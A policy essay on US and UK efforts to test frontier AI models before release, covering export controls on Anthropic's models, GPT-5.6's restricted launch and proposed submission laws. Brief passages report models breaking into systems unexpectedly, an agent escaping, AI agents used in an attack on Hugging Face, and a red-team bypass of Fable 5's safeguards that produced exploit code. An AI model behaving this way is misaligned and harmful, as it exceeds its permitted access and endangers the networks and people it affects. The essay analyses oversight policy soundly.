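An agreement between the two governments would be less burdensome for everyone. It could let both institutes test at the same time, or guarantee AISI a minimum number of days after the Americans finish. The October reversal removed the political drawback for now, but the public accounts mention no such guarantee. At the end of November, Burnham was still asking developers to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

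## How the voluntary scheme in the United States worked in 2026

The White House already had its own early-access scheme when it asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. The order made participation voluntary and gave the government no say over what developers released. Yet before the end of that month, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had launched a model to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government.

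### What the executive order set up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build a test and a framework for using it. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, led the work. They only had to consult NIST, so NIST's CAISI, which already had agreements with five developers, had at most a supporting role.

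The test is a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director. (The wording leaves it unclear whether the director decides where the threshold lies, which models reach it, or both.)

Whether the order's procedure applies to a model depends only on the model's cyber capability. A model that outscored every virologist on laboratory troubleshooting but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it for biological risks under its own agreements.

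Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development would qualify as a covered model. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, whose early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, not when it releases it to the public. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March. But the order doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before everyone else, so a developer can't work out when to submit from the order and its public launch date alone.

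The order also does not specify what happens after a worrying result. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but section 3 gives them no power to delay a release. Under its last clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The clause gives developers limited protection because it applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

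### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was only for vetted organisations doing defensive security work. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

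The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported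 that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models it compared, whereas the government has published no technical case. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI was under orders not to publish its assessments, so Anthropic is the only public source for that finding.

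CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release. It described the model as "cleared", but neither CAISI nor AISI clears models for release. A developer could thus submit to government testing and still lose its product three days after launch.

The legal basis was new too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce applied both to every foreign person. It had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and since 2009 it had published advice that using cloud software remotely is not an export.

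The main legal question is what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses Fable. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. Commerce could respond that a rival who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model on them. This argument is harder to make because the rules don't count sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert may be able to reconstruct the source code from it. Another argument, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that dangerous answers are themselves controlled technology. That would fit a ban on certain answers better than a ban on all access.

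On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after they began. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless.

Anthropic also had to agree to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep these commitments. Anthropic's ability to sell its current models therefore depended partly on its cooperation over future ones.

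### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Neither office had a benchmark result to cite, because the classified test was not due until August.

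On 26 June, OpenAI released all three versions, including the cheaper Terra and Luna, to around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer. The law firm Steptoe noted that the list of companies was not public and that others had no way to apply.

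OpenAI complied but objected publicly, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners who needed them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but wrote, in a post quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

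The administration approved the release on 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and OpenAI opened the models to the public two days later, ending a restricted period of 13 days. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes along the way. The next developer could not make those changes in advance without knowing what they were.

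### The unpublished framework

The framework was supposed to replace this improvisation with a repeatable process. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in November the administration was refusing to release key documents about it.

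Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that in October the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had a copy, or whether developers who took part could still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to AISI.

People familiar with the plans told Politico that officials would examine only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper ones, according to Semafor's *View*. If so, models like Terra and Luna, which OpenAI had to hold back in June, might now be exempt. But price is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker can run a cheap model many more times for the same money. The scheme would also exclude capable foreign open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

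### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of checks the companies promised: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

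The accord is broader than the executive order in the threats it covers, because its controls should address biological and chemical threats as well as cyber ones. The controls should also stop models from breaking into systems unexpectedly, a problem that several of the signatories had just disclosed. But none of the four layers involves giving the government a model, so a company could keep every promise in the accord without submitting anything for government testing.

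The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. Five days later, he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate policy and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

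On 3 December, officials met the companies and agreed deadlines, which made the accord easier to check. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will introduce controls on its models. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then.

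In January, a reviewer will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor. It will be harder to judge whether the auditor is any good, because the published dates come with no requirements about what the auditor must have access to or whether it must publish its findings.

### Whether this was licensing in practice

A scheme counts as licensing if a developer needs permission to release a model. By that measure, the executive order looks quite different from the two June cases.

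| | Order as written | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer need permission? | No | Not to launch, but foreign users needed a licence three days later | In practice, yes |
| What stood behind the decision? | Nothing | Export-control law | A request, made less than two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline |
| Were the criteria public? | No, the benchmark is classified | No | No |
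| Could anyone challenge it? | The order creates no enforceable rights | Yes, in court | Unclear, since OpenAI had agreed |

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become an involuntary licensing system. He repeated the argument on 26 June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), once the restrictions on GPT-5.6 were known. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because OpenAI already knew what had happened to Anthropic when OpenAI received its own request.

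The timing supports that reading but doesn't prove why OpenAI complied. The company had begun previewing GPT-5.6 to the government before the export controls, and probably before the order, so it did not start cooperating out of fear of the controls. But the controls may have changed how much it was willing to accept.

Officials have since made the threat explicit, so developers would be unwise to treat the scheme as optional. S&P Global (2026) reported that a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, how the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on the new task force, vowed to use export controls and other powers against companies that did not cooperate,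 according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

No developer is publicly known to have refused to take part and released a powerful model anyway, so nobody can be sure that the government would act against one, or that a court would allow it. The government also has less power over some developers than others. Export controls cut off Americans' access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and a company that learned to verify nationality could keep serving its American customers. If a developer had already published its model's weights, an order would come too late to recall the copies.

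The critics seem right about June, when the government decided who could use three new models and when. It is less certain that every release since then has needed permission. "Licensing" may also be too generous a term, because a licensing body normally publishes its requirements, accepts applications and gives reasons for its decisions. Ball complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what the requirements were.

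That lack of rules worries groups with very different politics. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it warns that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. The libertarian Cato Institute fears that officials could punish a company for political speech by calling its product unsafe. Cato overstates its case when it claims that no statute binds the government and that companies cannot go to court, since Commerce cited a statute and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Its point about giving reasons is stronger, because a company that has not been told why its model is dangerous has little to argue against.

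The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower criticism. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake, such as faulty test items that keep a dangerous model below the threshold.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, while NIST publishes criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

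### The case for the administration's approach

Speed is the best argument for using export controls. Kessler told Congress that a letter like the one Anthropic received does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A new regulation would normally require a public comment period. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, waiting weeks for approval or comments could have given attackers time to use it. The staged launch of GPT-5.6 was also fairly short, and AISI's later results on Zero Energy suggest that officials were worried about a real danger.

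But even when an emergency justifies acting first, the government should explain its action afterward. Commerce could have given Anthropic its technical evidence the following week and published a version without the dangerous details once the filter was in place.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but acknowledges that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A government may also want to use a model's discoveries before anyone else hears of them. CNA reported that officials and companies at the meeting on 3 December discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that affect the security of cryptography, and that the government did not consider these discoveries an immediate and widespread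 threat. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had told the US government about their findings first and were withholding their methods.

These reasons for secrecy apply much more to test items and unpatched flaws than to the framework's rules. Publishing how long a review takes, which office makes the decision or how a company can object would not help anyone attack a network. Semafor's columnist offers a more innocent explanation for the silence, that officials have not yet worked out much they could reveal. Even if that is right, the scheme is no more predictable.

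The administration also wanted to secure American systems before attackers or foreign governments had the same tools. This is a sensible use of early access, because a model that can find flaws in a power company's network can help the company fix them. This aim may explain why Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. That order disadvantages defenders in other countries and smaller American firms not chosen as partners.

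Supporters of a light system can also point to competition. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, argued in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that slowing American development would not stop adversaries from advancing. He thinks companies should bear much of the responsibility for safety, while the government keeps the ability to verify their claims and enforce the law. This is a reasonable case for short reviews, but unpredictable reviews can also slow companies down because they have to plan for a delay of unknown length.

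### What a developer could not find out in advance

A developer that wanted to do everything right in the summer of 2026 would have needed to know what would bring its model under government control, what evidence would count against it and how to contest the result.

Once the framework was ready, a developer could ask whether its model would be a covered frontier model. But the threshold was classified, so a company could not design a model to stay below it, and staff without security clearance might not be allowed to know how the model had scored. Smaller companies outside the scheme would know even less. Besides, the controls on Fable and Mythos did not depend on any designation, and the order does not prevent Commerce from acting against a model below the threshold.

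The standard of evidence was just as unclear. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because every known safeguard has some weakness. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scale measures how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to discover.

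The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these by Anthropic's account, since weaker models could do the same work, and high by Sacks' account. With a shared scale, both sides would have known what they needed to measure, though the facts would still have been unsettled. The government has not said what score on any scale would lead it to act.

Nobody has described a route of appeal. Section 5 of the order rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that disagrees with its designation can only ask the NSA to reconsider. A company facing export controls can apply for a licence or sue, but both take time. A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, but negotiation with the Commerce Secretary, rather than the lawsuit, restored access to the models. Such negotiation is easier for a company of Anthropic's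 size than for a small developer without access to the cabinet.

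## Writing a law that requires developers to submit models

In the summer of 2026, an American developer could not find out which models the government would want to examine or how to contest a decision. A law could settle both questions, but most laws now in force only require developers to provide documents about their models.

### What existing laws and bills require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell a state office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The report must state how much outside evaluators took part in assessing the model, though a developer can truthfully report that none did. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents,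 but neither law gives officials a right to test a model.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that refuse.

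This is a power to inspect models, and companies have no routine duty to submit them. The AI Office can evaluate a model only if the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which makes the power hard to use before release. The office therefore relies heavily on what companies tell it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that companies with the riskiest models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and that without such reports a regulator may not know a model is dangerous.

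Several federal bills would go further than the state laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to take part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and those that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the testing to the NSA and generally make its recommendations binding.

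Obernolte's bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require each of the largest developers to retain a private firm licensed by the Commerce Department as a verifier. The verifier would continuously assess how well the company manages catastrophic risk and report at least every six months, but it would not have to report on each model before release. A model could therefore be on sale for almost six months before a report covered it.

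OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it clause by clause. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model.

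| Text | What the developer must provide | Who examines the model | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (state laws) | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | The developer and anyone it chooses | The developer decides |
| EU AI Act (law) | Documents and incident reports, plus access if the AI Office demands it | AI Office or its appointed experts | The Commission can require changes, restriction or withdrawal |
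| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Participation in testing, with code, data and weights on request | Department of Energy | The release ban covers developers that do not comply, not those with bad scores |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Access before release | NSA | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Documents, plus a verifier's access for the largest developers | Licensed private verifier | The verifier recommends corrections and informs the Commerce Department |
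| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | Access before public release | CAISI | The developer publishes its response and decides |

### Who must submit, and at what stage

A law can select developers by how much computation they use in training, by their size or by what their models can do. The FRONTIER Act combines the first two and requires independent verification only for companies with both high revenue and high spending on AI. That exempts universities and most start-ups, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that had trained a frontier model and had nothing on sale yet. Selecting developers by their models' capabilities would avoid this gap, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the law covered it, so the law would also need a cheap screening test.

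The duty to submit a model could begin at training, internal use or release. Release is the easiest to observe, but a law that applied only from release would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI research model that supplied most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, lists weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in the country's safeguards.

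Submitting every checkpoint would be impractical, since developers save many of them and abandon some training runs. A law could instead require notice when a large run begins, access for testers before staff use the model widely as an agent, and access again before release. The FRONTIER Act has large developers send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries would help officials follow a trend, but they could arrive too late to prevent harm, because an agent can escape and cause it within hours.

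The law also needs to define "release", because companies often launch a model in stages. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, the access period ends when chosen partners get the model. The FRONTIER Act counts a model as deployed once any third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer could give testers early access without triggering the duties that come with deployment, but a private launch to 20 customers would trigger them. The drafter still has to stop companies from calling their first customers "evaluators" to avoid those duties.

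The law also has to say which updates require a new test. If every small update does, companies will delay security fixes, but if only large ones do, a company can make a big change in small steps. For example, a law might require retesting when a model scores 5 points higher than the previous version. Four updates of 4 points each would then raise the score by 16 points without a new test. The law should instead compare each version with the last one the government tested. It should also require a new test when the company publishes the weights or gives the model new tools, since either can make a model more dangerous without changing its score.

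### What access, and to which body

If the law says only that a developer must provide "access", a reluctant company could offer the same filtered service its customers use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act instead lets the government demand the model's weights. Testers could then examine a model however they liked, but the Department of Energy would hold copies of several companies' most valuable property, and a single theft could expose them all.

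A sensible default would be the second of the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues describe. At this level, the tester can fine-tune the model and use a version that does not refuse requests, while the model stays on the developer's servers. The tester could ask for deeper access if it gave written reasons. The FRONTIER Act adds a useful safeguard by requiring the verifier's report to describe any material limit on its access, so that readers can tell a thorough assessment from a restricted one.

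Choosing the tester is harder. The NSA has the classified knowledge and the hackers, but it also spies on foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that can break into them. Private verifiers are easier to set up in large numbers, but developers pay them. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show their independence from the industry. Verifiers could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

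Khan doubts that the United States needs private verifiers yet. Governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government team might start sooner and would not depend on the companies for its income. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that rival laboratories test one another's models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). They have the expertise, but each would learn its competitors' secrets and gain from delaying their launches.

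In Britain, the main dispute is whether AISI should enforce the law as well as run the tests. The campaign group ControlAI would turn AISI into a regulator that licenses frontier developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The Commons committee agrees on this point and wants a separate regulator. AISI would supply the evidence, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

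This arrangement has a good chance of preserving frank technical discussion if the law also limits what AISI must pass to the regulator. Companies will be careful about what they tell AISI if all of it is passed on. The law should specify what AISI has to report, such as a finished result above a danger threshold, and let it withhold early drafts and informal conversations.

### How long testers have

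A short deadline protects developers from indefinite testing delays. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, even because of a shortage of staff or hardware. Khan objects that this would weaken the requirement most when testers were busiest.

For example, an institute might be able to test three models at once and need 20 business days, or four weeks, for each. If six models arrive in the same week and the law allows 30 days, the institute would finish the first three on day 28 but need until day 56 for the others. With automatic release, those other three could go on sale on day 30, after two days of testing. One 30-day extension, as in Gottheimer's bill, would give the institute time to finish all six.

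The opposite default, barring a model from sale until the testers finish, is also dangerous because an agency could block a model by doing nothing. A fair compromise seems to be a single extension with published reasons, followed by automatic permission to release. The testing period should start only when the testers have working access and the documents they need. Otherwise, a company could use up half of it by failing to provide a working login.

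The law's starting date raises a similar problem. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress does this before CAISI has the staff and methods for its new job, the state duties will end before the federal ones work. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory no earlier than a year after the Commerce Department first licenses a verifier that has capacity to take a client. This avoids requiring developers to use a service that nobody offers, but an administration that disliked the requirement could delay it by not licensing any verifiers.

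### What follows a bad result

A developer that has to publish the findings but can still release the model risks damage to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. That may be enough for moderate dangers. Khan notes that liability comes too late for the worst ones, because a court award cannot undo a catastrophe. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a different scheme, modelled on American aviation regulation. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

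A law that lets the government block a model needs a standard for deciding when to do so. Under the FRONTIER Act, the standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a reasonable question, but no test can answer it, because someone still has to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of disaster. A fixed score is easier to apply and to contest, though it may rest on faulty test items. The law could use the score to trigger a short pause and have a named official weigh the benefits and risks and publish reasons for the decision.

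Small differences in wording could decide real cases. The FRONTIER Act does not count the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker AI models could produce the same exploit. Under the Act's wording, that would not have been enough, and Anthropic would have needed to find the material in another source, such as a published paper.

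Penalties also have to be large enough to deter developers. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for breaking its reporting rules is at most $1 million a day for each violation, so a single violation would have to last 300 days to cost as much. If a submission law used the same daily penalty, releasing a model 30 days early would cost up to $30 million. The developer takes in about $820 million in 30 days. If the new model raised that by only 5%, the extra $41 million would exceed the fine, though some of it would go toward running the model. A court order to stop is therefore a more convincing threat than the fine, and the bill lets the attorney general seek one.

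### Appeals and secrets

An appeal has to be quick to be useful. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so a three-month appeal over the first would have ended after the second was released. A small panel of technical experts could decide within days whether the testers had made a mistake, and a court could deal with legal questions afterwards. Any pause should end on a fixed date unless the government persuades the panel to extend it, so that the government can't prolong the pause simply by delaying the appeal.

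The EU offers a fuller right of review than the American voluntary scheme. The AI Office must give its reasons when it demands access, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But a court would struggle to review a score based on secret test items. The panel needs members with security clearance who can examine the items on the developer's behalf, and the law has to give them that right because an intelligence agency is unlikely to grant it voluntarily.

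Trade secrets need similar care. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that if a law guarantees the confidentiality of a company's data, the government may owe compensation for disclosing it. A submission law should therefore state exactly what officials can publish. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from public reports, but they must justify each redaction and send the government a complete copy, so that officials can check whether a redaction hides a secret or just an embarrassing result.

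The law can also protect the secrecy of test items. AISI now asks developers not to log them. A statute could forbid developers to keep the items or train on them, penalise those who do, and give the tester a right to inspect the logs. It could also exempt items still in use from freedom of information requests. That exemption should not cover the scores, or the public would learn less from compulsory testing than it did from the voluntary tests of 2024.

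### Britain's missing bill

British governments have come close to such a law before. In May 2024, a Commons committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that failed to submit its models for testing, according to Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries. Naming developers costs almost nothing and requires no new regulator, but it works only on companies that care about their reputation in Britain.

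Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, a pledge quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In January 2025, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on proposals, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The government also promised to give AISI a basis in law.

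The planned bill would have made companies give AISI their models for testing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the Trump administration. One source said ministers also worried that the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found that there had been no progress under Burnham either, as of September 2026.

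That month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent their release. It called for a new law and a single AI regulator. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), high-risk systems might need approval before release or use, so the committee was considering licensing as well as testing.

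In a report published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither AISI access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether its models met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

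The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access and have their systems reassessed after any material change. The new regulator could delay or prohibit a release, suspend a service, and pause dangerous training or testing. These powers go well beyond mandatory submission, and a government that accepted the committee's evidence could still choose a narrower law that gave AISI a right to test models but left the release decision to the company.

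Ministers have not accepted either version. In April 2026, Narayan told Parliament that nearly all AI should be regulated at the point of use. In August he said the government would look at compulsory testing if it became a better way to protect the public, ITPro reported. In September, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. By the end of November, Burnham was asking other countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street. British law still gives AISI no right to carry out such checks.

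### The case for compulsion

The economic argument is that requiring every developer to submit its models removes the advantage of skipping a test, as the earlier example with two developers showed. A company that wants to wait for the results no longer has to worry that its rival won't. This may be why some developers support a mandate. OpenAI already gives CAISI its models, so mandatory evaluation would add little to what it does now and would require more of competitors that do less. The idea could still be sound even though OpenAI has a selfish reason to propose it.

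A law would also cover developers that do not want to take part. Meta was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026. Under a voluntary scheme, the government learns least about the companies that refuse, and there is no reason to expect their models to be safer.

Mandatory submission would also give AISI some independence from developers, because it could publish a harsh report on one model without worrying that the developer would withhold the next. A fixed term for its director would give it some protection from ministers.

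### Objections and replies

Testing takes time, and a month's delay can matter in a fast-moving industry. If a law delays every release by 30 days, customers will always be about a month behind what the developer could have sold them, although new models will come out just as often. Foreign competitors without such a rule would gain that month. Security teams would also wait longer for tools that could find flaws in their own networks. Government testers could avoid much of the delay by working alongside the company's own testers on a nearly finished version. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in four days. A laboratory trial in biology can't fit into any reasonable window, so a law should not make release depend on one.

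The shortage of testers is a more serious obstacle, especially at CAISI. More money would help, but Khan thinks the main constraint is people, because the few who can do this work earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Hiring from those companies is almost unavoidable, so the law needs rules on conflicts of interest. Congress could also charge developers for the tests. The FRONTIER Act would already charge them a fee to cover the cost of registration. It would be much better to start with the two or three most capable new models each year than to cover dozens and test them badly.

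A third worry is that politicians would abuse the power. The events of June 2026 make this worry reasonable, but officials acted then through export controls and an informal request, without a submission law. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would leave less room for favouritism, provided that it also limited officials' existing powers. If Congress left the Commerce Department free to act as it did against Anthropic, developers would have to submit their models and still face the same uncertainty. Each power added to the bill also increases the danger, since officials could embarrass or delay a company by ordering a test but could ruin it by forbidding a release.

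The same distinction matters in American free speech law. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he considers it unclear whether weights are speech. These might resemble the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to go to court to justify a ban, could restrain a film only briefly before then, and was subject to a prompt judicial decision.

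A law that requires developers to submit a model but not to wait for approval is easier to defend, because they can still publish. But if weights are speech, even a compulsory 30-day wait would restrict publication. OpenAI's plan to make developers publish CAISI's findings might raise a separate objection, since the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. CAISI could avoid that problem by publishing the findings itself.

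Open-weight and foreign models are harder to cover. The Commons committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, make most of the advanced models. In September 2026, the British government rejected an emergency "kill switch" because blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good argument against relying on a national ban but a weaker one against testing, because British hospitals and banks can still learn from tests of a foreign model what to prepare for.

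A country can also make submission a condition of selling a model to its residents, just as the EU requires sellers to follow its own rules. A large market has more influence here, because a company may choose not to sell in a smaller one like Britain. The condition would not affect a developer that posts its weights online and sells nothing. AISI can test public weights without anyone's permission, but too late to prevent the release. Testing before release matters most for open-weight developers the law does cover, because they can't recall a model or see how people misuse it.

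A British law requiring submission could also conflict with American export controls. If the US government used them to forbid an American company to share a model with AISI, the company could not obey both governments. It would probably obey its own and keep the model out of Britain. The British law would be far more useful if the US agreed to respect it. That agreement may be hard to get, since Trump sees no need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

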